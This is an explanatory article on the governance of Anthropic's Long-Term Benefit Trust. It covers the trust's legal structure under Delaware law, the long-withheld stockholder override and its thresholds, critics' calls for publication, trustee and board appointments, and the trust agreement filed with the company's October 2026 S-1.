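# The Trust Agreement of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, unpublished from 2023 to October 2026

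## What the Trust Agreement is and what Anthropic said about it in 2023

The Trust Agreement is the contract that creates Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees, up to five in number, have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic described the agreement in September 2023 but withheld the text for three years. On 26 October 2026 it filed a trust agreement with its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), published that day, lists the agreement as Exhibit 99.1, one of 33 exhibits. Anthropic became a listed company the following month.

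From 2023 to 2026, the dispute was mostly about one sentence in Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust. It disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but outsiders could not find out how large a majority was needed or which stockholders it had to include. Anthropic's S-1 filing has since supplied much of this information, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Delaware law explains why the terms stayed in a private contract for so long.

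### From a trustee's vote to a seat on the board

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. In its September 2023 post on the Trust, Anthropic argued that each of these powers pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. The general public, which may suffer the most harm from advanced AI, has no contract with the company and none of these powers.

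Anthropic began by organising as a public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the specific public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

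The law limits both this duty and who can enforce it. A director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million. A director who was informed and had no conflict of interest satisfies the duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision.

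Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate and trust cases, first ruled on these duties in July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) summarise the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A privately held public benefit corporation needed capital, and its board agreed to a financing that would raise investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court dismissed their claims and held that directors who sell control of such a company cannot aim only at the best price for stockholders, as directors of a conventional corporation must. Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm helped to design the Trust, conclude that disinterested and informed boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". That flexibility covers a board that delays a profitable AI system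 for safety, and probably also one that weighs the same risks and releases the system anyway. Much therefore depends on who the directors are, and so on who elects them.

The Trust exists to change who elects Anthropic's directors. Legally, it is a purpose trust. In the familiar kind of trust, a trustee looks after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) lets the terms of the trust appoint someone to enforce it. The Court of Chancery makes the appointment if the terms name nobody or the last such person can no longer serve. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* (2025) calls this person an "enforcer" and allows a trust's terms to give one person the exclusive right to enforce those terms. The change applies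 to trusts regardless of when they were created, including Anthropic's.

The trustees hold Class T stock, a special class that Anthropic created for the Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it on the cover as stock that has no economic rights and generally carries only the power to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The Trust once held 1,000 Class T shares and has held one since September 2026, with the same power.

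The trustees vote among themselves, and the Trust uses its Class T stock to put the person they chose into one of that class's board seats. The new director then votes on the company's business like any other director. The trustees do not run Anthropic and have no direct say over whether it releases a model, but they can replace the directors who do.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), describes the company's seven-seat board as it stood in early October 2026. Common stockholders had elected two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, which had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Trust therefore had a majority of the seats but not of the votes,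 and if its three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have broken the tie. The listing changed who elects the directors outside the Trust's control. The co-founders' company now holds the single share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including those elections.

### Which document controls what

The certificate of incorporation gives Class T stock its votes. It also requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain major actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares. The requirement does not let the Trust veto these actions, but notice has some value because the Trust can replace directors.

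The Trust Agreement covers who the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are, how they are chosen, what they must pursue, and who can change the terms or enforce them. The certificate showed how much power the Trust had over the board, but only the agreement set out who had power over the Trust. The certificate of September 2026 allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock only with the Trust's own consent, and nothing else in it let stockholders override the trustees. Because Anthropic had announced in 2023 that they could, loops concluded that the mechanism "must live in the LTBT itself."

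Outsiders could read the certificate because a corporation is created through a public filing. Anyone can request a copy from Delaware's Division of Corporations, although the legal-services company UpCounsel warns that the free online search may not produce the document itself. Anthropic's trust is a common law trust, which requires no filing. According to the legal treatise *Delaware Trusts*, nothing goes into the public records when someone creates such a trust, and the trust's own instrument is the only guide to what a trustee may do. Critics therefore could not request a copy of the Trust Agreement from a public office, and until the S-1, it would become public only if Anthropic and the trustees chose to publish it.

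At least one other private contract was relevant. The certificate refers to a Voting Agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party, and loops speculated that it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. No outsider could check this in early October 2026.

### Anthropic's post of September 2023

Anthropic had written a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021, then reworked the legal structure and looked for members before the committee's first election was due. The 2023 post described the result as an experiment that the company was not yet ready to recommend to others.

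It described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board had picked the initial group after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
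- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosts effective altruism projects

Trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic was supposed to have no part in choosing trustees after the founding group. The Trust has continued to add members since then. In January 2026, it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California (Anthropic, 2026).

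The trustees' share of the board seats would grow as Anthropic passed time and fundraising milestones, and would in any case reach a majority within four years. Anthropic expected the Trust to involve itself in rarer and larger matters than day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One example was making sure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they were tempted to be first to market.

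Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to the arrangement to have the trustees' agreement. But because the structure was experimental, it had included "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders change the Trust and its powers without that agreement. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust's power phased in. Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering this, since no public record would have forced it to. However, it didn't say how large the supermajorities had to be, and a supermajority can be anything from a little over half to nearly all.

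### What the company's lawyers added

The next month, Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum published a fuller account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by John Morley, who teaches at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As outside counsel, the three had helped to design and draft the arrangement, so they are better sources on its contents than on its merits.

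They gave the phase-in numbers. On what was then a board of five, the trustees would elect one director, later two, and eventually three. They also explained how anyone could amend the terms. The Trust Agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all shared one set of procedures for any change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Such a change needed the consent of one of the following:

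- the trustees and the stockholders
- the trustees and the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board
- a supermajority of the stockholders, without the trustees

Morley and colleagues do not explain why trustees and directors can amend the agreement together only for a limited time. One likely reason is that once the trustees elect most of the board, they would be agreeing with their own appointees. Stockholders eventually have a part in every possible amendment, while the trustees can be left out of some. The trustees' security therefore depends on the size of the supermajority, and the lawyers were no more specific about it than their client, saying only that it "grows larger over time".

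Their account of the shared procedures is also hard to reconcile with the certificate that loops read three years later, under which the Trust's stock could not be converted without the Trust's consent. Anthropic may have changed the certificate in between, or the override may always have worked some other way, but there was no way to tell without the agreement.

The lawyers disclosed that the agreement authorised the company to enforce the Trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held a sufficient percentage of its equity for a sufficient period. Anthropic's post had left this out, and the lawyers mentioned no other enforcers. If the trustees became too timid about safety, those with a clear right to sue them would be the company they were supposed to check and its larger, longer-standing investors. Under the statute, a person with more than a general public interest in the trust's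 purpose could also ask the Court of Chancery to appoint an enforcer, but since the 2025 amendment a trust's terms can rule this out.

The article also showed that the trustees were less separate from the company than the phrase "independent body" in Anthropic's post might suggest. Before appointing a new trustee, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though apparently they did not have to follow them. They relied for information on a contract with the company that let them request whatever was reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A further "Administrative Trustee", a Delaware trust institution, served only to keep the Trust under Delaware law and in Delaware's courts.

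These two accounts made up most of what the public had to go on. When AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took stock of the evidence, it counted three public sources on the Trust in all. Between them, the 2023 post and the lawyers' article left out:

- the percentage of stockholders that could override the trustees, at any stage, and when it would rise
- whose shares counted toward that percentage, and whether stockholders voted together or class by class
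- how much stock a group needed, and for how long it must have held it, before it could enforce the Trust
- the fundraising milestones that would give the trustees more seats
- the exact wording of the trustees' duty, which Anthropic paraphrased as ensuring that the company "responsibly balances" the interests at stake and its lawyers as ensuring that it "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission
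- the text of the Trust Agreement

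## The case that the agreement had to be published before the Trust could be trusted

On 27 May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman posted *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes called the Trust an experiment but mostly cited it as a reason to expect the company to put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit. Yet Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms the company had not published. He argued that publishing the terms would do the company little harm unless they were weak, so he suspected that Anthropic gained from the ambiguity.

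This power can matter even if stockholders never use it, because trustees who expect to lose their own powers once they cost investors money have a reason to avoid a confrontation. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried made the same prediction two years later, in an interview with Gioino (2026) for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. If investors strongly disliked what the trustees were planning, Fried said, "I expect the guardians will back off." Fried thinks this restraint makes the arrangement workable, while Stein-Perlman feared that it left the Trust unable to do anything stockholders disliked.

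The trustees would have to take the threat seriously if two or three large investors could reach the undisclosed supermajority together, but could usually ignore it if nearly every stockholder had to agree. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman thought Amazon and Google might hold a large fraction of the shares.

Publishing the agreement mattered to people deciding how much to rely on the trustees, such as prospective employees. It would not have changed what the trustees dared to do, since they could presumably read the agreement already. One reader of the post argued that prospective employees and others in their position should start out sceptical, because few boards restrain their companies well. The reader added that the difficulty of proving in public that a board is an exception is no reason to give its company the benefit of the doubt.

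Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy. Above all, Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any change, and explain what the Trust was currently doing. Stein-Perlman did not ask for the Trust to have as much power as possible, and thought other groups perhaps should have some power over it, in case the trustees did something illegitimate or the Trust collapsed, or simply to satisfy investors.

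### What publication would have cost

The weakest part of this argument is inferring from Anthropic's silence that the terms were bad. Companies keep their contracts private by default, and a company with a strong Trust might have kept the agreement private out of habit or because its investors preferred it.

These explanations are better reasons for withholding the full agreement than for withholding its most important numbers. Anthropic could have given a percentage without naming an investor. Stein-Perlman also suggested ways to check the agreement without making its text public. An auditor could read it and publish an impression, and Stein-Perlman later offered to accept a reader bound by confidentiality.

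Such an agreement can also be published in full. The Oversight Board (2019), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, publishes the agreement of the trust behind it, a Delaware purpose trust like Anthropic's. Some of the terms are awkward for a body meant to be independent of Meta. Meta appoints the trustees, and they can amend the agreement only with its consent. Meta can also direct a trustee to resign without cause during the last six months of any term and during an opening period of each renewed term. A revision appears to have lengthened that opening period from six months to twelve, which would let Meta direct a trustee to resign without cause during half of each three-year renewed term.

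Anyone judging the board's independence can weigh these clauses and see when they change. The comparison is limited because this trust elects none of Meta's directors and no outside investors are parties to the agreement. Anthropic may have had more people to consult before publishing. But the Trust's legal form did not prevent publication, and a company can evidently survive publishing terms that favour it.

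### The certificate Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024

On 11 June 2024, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and its past versions from the State of Delaware, and later shared copies in a public folder. They were useful partly because little else was available. Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it does not have to file public documents with the US tax authority every year (Willison, 2026). The copies also show that Anthropic changed its stated public benefit from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit in later versions.

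The certificate contained percentages that Anthropic had left out of its public account. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, called them the only new information of moderate importance. Amending the certificate's provisions on the Trust's stock took the approval of at least 75% of the board and also a vote of the stockholders. The stockholders could give their approval in two ways. One was a class-by-class vote, which had to succeed in three separate groups. The other was a pooled vote, which counted all the eligible votes together. The requirements, as Stein-Perlman quoted them, rose in November 2025:

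| Stockholder vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Class by class: founders' voting common stock | majority | 75% |
| Class by class: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | majority | 50% |
| Class by class: all other voting preferred stock | majority | 75% |
| Pooled: all counted votes | 75% | 85% |

A reader quoted the formula for the date in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The Trust's power would finish phasing in on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Stein-Perlman gave the date as November 2024, and the higher thresholds applied a year later. The $6 billion figure was one of the fundraising milestones that Anthropic had not disclosed.

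The 85% threshold protects the Trust less than it appears to, because a change that fails in a pooled vote can still pass class by class. In a pooled vote, a change needs 85% of the counted votes, so a fairly small group of stockholders sympathetic to the Trust could block it with just over 15%.

Suppose the founders have 20 of 100 votes, the Series A investors 10, later investors with voting preferred stock 40, and employees and other holders of common stock 30. A pooled vote needs 85 votes, so the employees and other common stockholders can easily block it. They have no say in the class-by-class vote, which needs only 15 of the founders' votes, 5 from the Series A investors and 30 from the later investors. A change could therefore pass with 50 votes.

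On these numbers, the founders could block both kinds of vote if they voted together. If they had only 10 of the 100 votes, they could still block a class-by-class vote, but the other stockholders could outvote them in a pooled one. Whether the founders could protect the Trust, and whether anyone who wanted to change it needed their support, therefore depended on how many votes they held, which Anthropic had not published.

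The certificate excluded the Trust's own Class T stock and any nonvoting preferred stock from the supermajority count. Brian Israel of Anthropic told a journalist in 2024 that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither would count toward a supermajority. This removed the most obvious threat to the Trust, but it gave the remaining investors more power than their stakes suggested. For example, if 60% of a company's equity carries no votes, an investor with 6.5% of the equity has just over 16% of the votes, enough to block a pooled vote that requires 85%.

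Stein-Perlman could not determine from public information who held the voting shares. Some Series C shares, from a later funding round, had votes and others did not, and public information did not show which investors held which kind. Voting power could also change hands. The certificate required Anthropic to give the Trust five days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but did not know what drawbacks that would have for the company.

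The board requirement gave the Trust more certain protection. On a board of five, a 75% vote requires four directors, so any two can block an amendment. The trustees were due to gain the power to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November. As long as their appointees stayed loyal to the Trust, stockholders could not weaken it by amending the certificate. Stein-Perlman accepted this, but pointed out that the board requirement did not necessarily protect the Trust from changes made through the Trust Agreement.

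None of this was embarrassing for Anthropic. Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update" and later tentatively judged the thresholds to be very reasonable. Anthropic had kept quiet about numbers that would have done it little harm, so its silence about the Trust Agreement is less of a sign that the terms were weak. But the request for publication did not depend on that inference, because Stein-Perlman still expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the agreement.

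### The worry about enforcement

That expectation rested partly on the enforcement clause that Morley and colleagues had disclosed. Stein-Perlman thought the clause sounded like a straightforward way for Anthropic or its stockholders to subvert the Trust.

Stein-Perlman largely withdrew this objection in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. An independent person had explained that such clauses were normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. But the explanation fits the law on purpose trusts, which need an enforcer because they have no beneficiaries.

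Even so, it was hard to know how reassuring this was without seeing the rules. Another reader asked whether the trustees' duty, as the lawyers had paraphrased it, required them to make sure the company turned a profit. If so, stockholders might have been able to sue the trustees for putting safety too far ahead of revenue; otherwise they would have had much less to sue over.

### The certificate of September 2026

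The thresholds that Stein-Perlman had reported are mostly consistent with loops's finding that the September 2026 certificate contained no stockholder override, although the two seemed to conflict. The certificate did require a supermajority of several classes of shares before the Trust's stock could be converted, but it also required the Trust's consent, so stockholders could not use that vote to bypass the trustees.

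Stein-Perlman had noticed similar wording in 2024. Read literally, it meant that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust before then. But the section on amendments seemed to allow Anthropic to do that with enough votes. Stein-Perlman called the literal reading "crazy" and set it aside, but suggested that Anthropic's "failsafe" might be in the Trust Agreement. loops came to the same view with more confidence.

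If they were right, 75% and 85% were the thresholds for amending the certificate, and no outsider knew whether the same figures applied to the failsafe. People applied the figures to the failsafe anyway. In late 2025, a LessWrong contributor who had paid $60 for a copy of the March 2025 certificate listed 85% of the voting stock as one way to override the Trust. This was a reasonable reading of the only numbers available, and Anthropic could have confirmed or corrected it in a sentence.

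loops asked Anthropic to publish both the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement. Given Anthropic's stated public benefit, loops argued, the public has an interest in knowing who controls the company. loops also expected that the stock market listing might bring the documents out, and thought that a delay of a month or two would not be too bad.

A third contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, was also private. According to loops, earlier versions of the certificate referred to a secret list of matters requiring approval by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. Three directors appointed by the Trust to a five-member board would have made up only 60%, so they could not have approved those matters alone. The September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule, though loops thought the private agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders'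 director some powers.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changed, and raised the possibility that the Trust Agreement prevented the Trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. But the post also expressed doubt that documents would settle much, because a company that has to keep raising money has a reason to please investors whatever its contracts allow, and people may give the formal structure too much weight. On this view, a reassuring Trust Agreement would have removed only one of several reasons for distrust.

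By then, the question also mattered to people with no special interest in AI safety. On 22 October 2026, Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had been courting stock market investors while the terms of the Trust remained undisclosed. His article, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important company decisions, but loops had found only a right to advance notice in the certificate. Francis may have meant the votes of the Trust's directors, or a power in a contract that loops could not read.

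Safety advocates had worried that stockholders could overrule the trustees too easily. Someone buying shares might worry that overruling them would be too hard, and would need to see the same clauses. Anthropic filed its S-1 four days after the article appeared, with a trust agreement among the exhibits.

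## The case for an override and for limited disclosure

The trustees choose their own successors and own no shares, so they face neither elections nor a personal loss if profits fall. If they became reckless, or devoted to some cause of their own, nobody inside the Trust would have much reason to stop them. The best argument for the stockholder override is that it lets people outside the Trust correct the trustees' mistakes.

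In its September 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that one of its hardest design problems was reconciling its wish for a Trust that stockholders could not easily dismantle when the stakes were high with its view that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try. Morley and colleagues compared the trustees to the directors of a hospital, who also pick their successors. The comparison leaves out that state attorneys general typically enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, even if their offices are stretched. This difference favours the override, because Anthropic's Trust is not a charity. Its trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers can re-evaluate them often, but peers who share a mistake are unlikely to notice it.

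Anthropic argued that the threshold should rise because, by the time the trustees gained more seats, it would have learned more and would need fewer revisions, while more would depend on its decisions. The principle is sensible, but the schedule depended on fundraising as well as time. Fundraising brought the trustees' right to a majority of the board forward to November 2024, when they had elected only one director. By then, Anthropic had raised the money but had not gained much of the experience that was supposed to justify a firmer commitment.

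None of this explains why the override should belong to stockholders, whose influence the Trust was meant to limit. A court or a panel of outsiders could also remove bad trustees. But stockholders have money at stake and would notice quickly if the trustees were wrecking the company.

### What trustees nobody can remove might do

The most detailed defence of the override comes from Fried and Reiter (2026), *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino covered in *Fortune* on 1 June 2026. Fried and Reiter looked for companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed "guardians" override them for a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests. They found only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

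Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board whose directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The announcement set off counter-boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost far more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors had wanted to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls, but their decision led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

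The directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Fried and Reiter recount that about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers with the strongest reputations for caring about safety later founded competitors.

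Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will hurt investors and also defeat their own mission. They trace this risk to incentives. A company can reward managers for profit because it can measure profit, but "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended to reward in the same way. Guardians therefore have no pay tied to results, and no superior can dismiss them. Earlier critics had mostly concluded that guardians would do too little and let the company drift toward profit. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that guardians may also do too much.

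Two failures are not much evidence, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper. The cases also support the older criticism better than the paper suggests, because the guardians lost both times. Unilever got around its directors within about a year, and OpenAI's employees defeated their company's directors within days, although neither company's investors had any formal power to remove the directors. Guardians with full legal protection can evidently start a crisis they cannot win, so the override's main benefit may be to prevent the crisis by making trustees negotiate first.

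### Whether investors would pay for a company without one

Building advanced AI takes more money than any founder has. In February 2026 alone, Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors who can neither elect a majority of the board nor remove the people who elect it have to rely on those people's goodwill, and Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations give investors little protection. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could legally give profit a weight of only 20%. They call shares in companies with guardians who can't be removed risky, and predict that few founders will choose the arrangement again. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI and later started AI companies, seem to have reached a similar view. According to Gioino, neither of their companies adopted guardians.

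OpenAI is a counterexample, because it has raised many billions of dollars with guardians whom its investors cannot dismiss. Investors will apparently accept the risk if the company is attractive enough. Anthropic in mid-2023 was smaller and had less bargaining power, so it may have had to accept an override to have a Trust at all. In their accounts that year, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers wrote that investors had asked for the override, though the lawyers did say that it "safeguards the interests of stockholders". In the same funding round, Anthropic also created a board seat for investors so that they would always have a director.

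### A flaw or a strength

Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and think it makes the trustees less able to hurt investors but also less able to carry out their mission. They expect the second effect to be large enough that regulators should not rely on guardians of this kind to protect the public. They also argue that a guardian at one company may not protect the public much, because competitors without guardians will take up any profitable project the company abandons.

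They still prefer a Trust with the switch to one without it, because they think stockholders would be most likely to use it when the trustees seemed unreasonable and few outsiders would defend them. If humanity really were in danger, they think, a supermajority of stockholders would probably not object strongly to directors who put safety first, and even those who did object might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Trustees who understand when stockholders are likely to act will avoid unreasonable decisions and so keep their freedom to make reasonable ones.

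The override works well when a danger or a folly is obvious, but cases in between are harder. Suppose the trustees' directors want to hold back a profitable model because they believe it has a one in fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, and the stockholders' own experts put the chance near zero. Nobody can show who is right before the release. The stockholders could honestly regard the directors as unreasonable, and a director who expects that reaction may never propose the delay. The override therefore protects against bad trustees but can also hinder good ones who cannot prove their point. How serious this flaw is depends mostly on the threshold for an override, which Fried and Reiter did not know in May 2026.

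### Why Anthropic might have kept the text private

Neither Anthropic's 2023 post nor its lawyers' article gives a reason for withholding the Trust Agreement. Any explanation is therefore an inference, and the simplest is that companies do not usually publish their private contracts.

A company in Anthropic's position also had more specific reasons to keep the text private. Each funding round brought in new investors who could ask for different terms. If the text had been public, outsiders would have treated every amendment as a retreat or a concession, an inconvenience for a company that has called its structure an experiment and expects to revise it. Large private investors could presumably read the terms in confidence before they bought. Someone buying a few shares through a broker cannot negotiate for that access, which may be why the text first appeared with the S-1.

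These are respectable reasons, but the secrecy also made the override harder to defend. Fried and Reiter, who approved of the arrangement, wanted to know whether the co-founders could protect the Trust from the other investors. Each of the seven co-founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company, or about 13% together. If all equity had counted equally, they could have blocked an override that needed 90% of the votes, but not one that needed two-thirds. Without knowing the threshold, Fried and Reiter could say only that the co-founders might make the override harder to use, or impossible. They also could not rule out that the agreement restricted the trustees' power to remove directors they had elected.

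### The directors the Trust elected

Defenders of the Trust can also point to its record of appointing directors. Anthropic announced at the end of May 2024 that the trustees had elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, to the board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined on 13 February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April. Anthropic said that Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

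That met the 2023 promise of a majority within four years, more than a year early. But the trustees were slow to use their powers. Anthropic had once scheduled their first election for 2023, but Kreps joined the board in 2024, days after Stein-Perlman had publicly asked whether the Trust was powerless. The trustees were due to gain a second seat in July 2024 and took about ten months to elect Hastings. They reached a majority about 17 months after they were due to gain the right to one. A careful search could explain some of these delays, and nothing suggests that stockholders caused them. Still, trustees who take this long to fill a seat are poorly prepared for a crisis that lasts only a week.

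The majority may also have been less independent than it sounded. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him, and loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had. Fried and Reiter instead listed Liddell as a director elected by common stockholders and counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the four directors elected by the Trust. By their count, the trustees' majority in April 2026 depended on an executive whom the board oversees.

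The Trust's majority lasted just over five weeks, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest. In the months that followed, the Trust lacked a majority because the trustees had left their own seat empty, and no stockholder override was needed. In October, loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

### The trustees themselves

The Trust had its full five members only until December 2023, when Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, as a replacement for one of them. In January 2026, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson finished their terms and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, leaving three trustees. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the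 Federal Reserve, joined on 9 July, Reuters reported.

Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. On 21 October, five days before the S-1, the Trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, leaving one place open, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the five founding trustees still serving.

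These are accomplished people, and Bernanke and Stubbs in particular do not need Anthropic's approval. But they are less specialised in AI safety than the Trust's founders. Christiano had founded an AI safety organisation, and no later trustee has a similar background. Mowshowitz concluded after reading the S-1 that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Whether that is a weakness depends on what one wants from trustees, who appoint directors and do not test models.

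Cuéllar's move is harder to defend, because a trustee who can expect a senior post at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of management and paid only for their time and service. Cuéllar may have met both conditions throughout, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected any decision.

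The trustees have said little in public about how they use their influence. Anthropic says they advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. When Cuéllar and Bernanke joined, Shah praised their experience and stressed the importance of the institutions built around AI, but named no decision that the trustees had changed or opposed. In the January announcement, Bahl and Robinson, who were leaving, praised the seriousness and commitment of Anthropic's leadership.

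The record shows that the trustees elected directors and that stockholders let them, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the two groups disagreed. AI Lab Watch had seen no public proof in 2024 that the Trust could defy stockholders, and two years later Fried still described the arrangement as untested. The trustees and stockholders may have agreed on everything important, or the trustees may have won arguments in private or dropped proposals that they expected investors to resist. An outsider would see no public conflict in any of these cases. Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, and anyone judging that arrangement by its public record in 2020 would have thought it was working.

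## What the agreement filed in October 2026 provides

Anthropic filed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its S-1 and a founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. According to Rijo's inventory, the filing also made public an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and five charter and bylaw documents. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, and the withheld items Rijo lists are all commercial, such as chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. The terms below come from the prospectus and published accounts of the filing, not from Exhibit 99.1 itself.

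Some of these terms are newer than 2023. In 2023, the company's lawyers described a Trust that would eventually elect three of five directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven to February 2026. Trustees must now also notify a board committee of new appointments, and the 2023 accounts did not mention that committee. The filed agreement therefore probably differs from the 2023 text.

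### The votes that surround the Trust

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company, with one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
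| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The powers of Class T and Class F apply to different decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding them together as shares of one vote. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, so the co-founders choose those three if they agree among themselves. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute either power.

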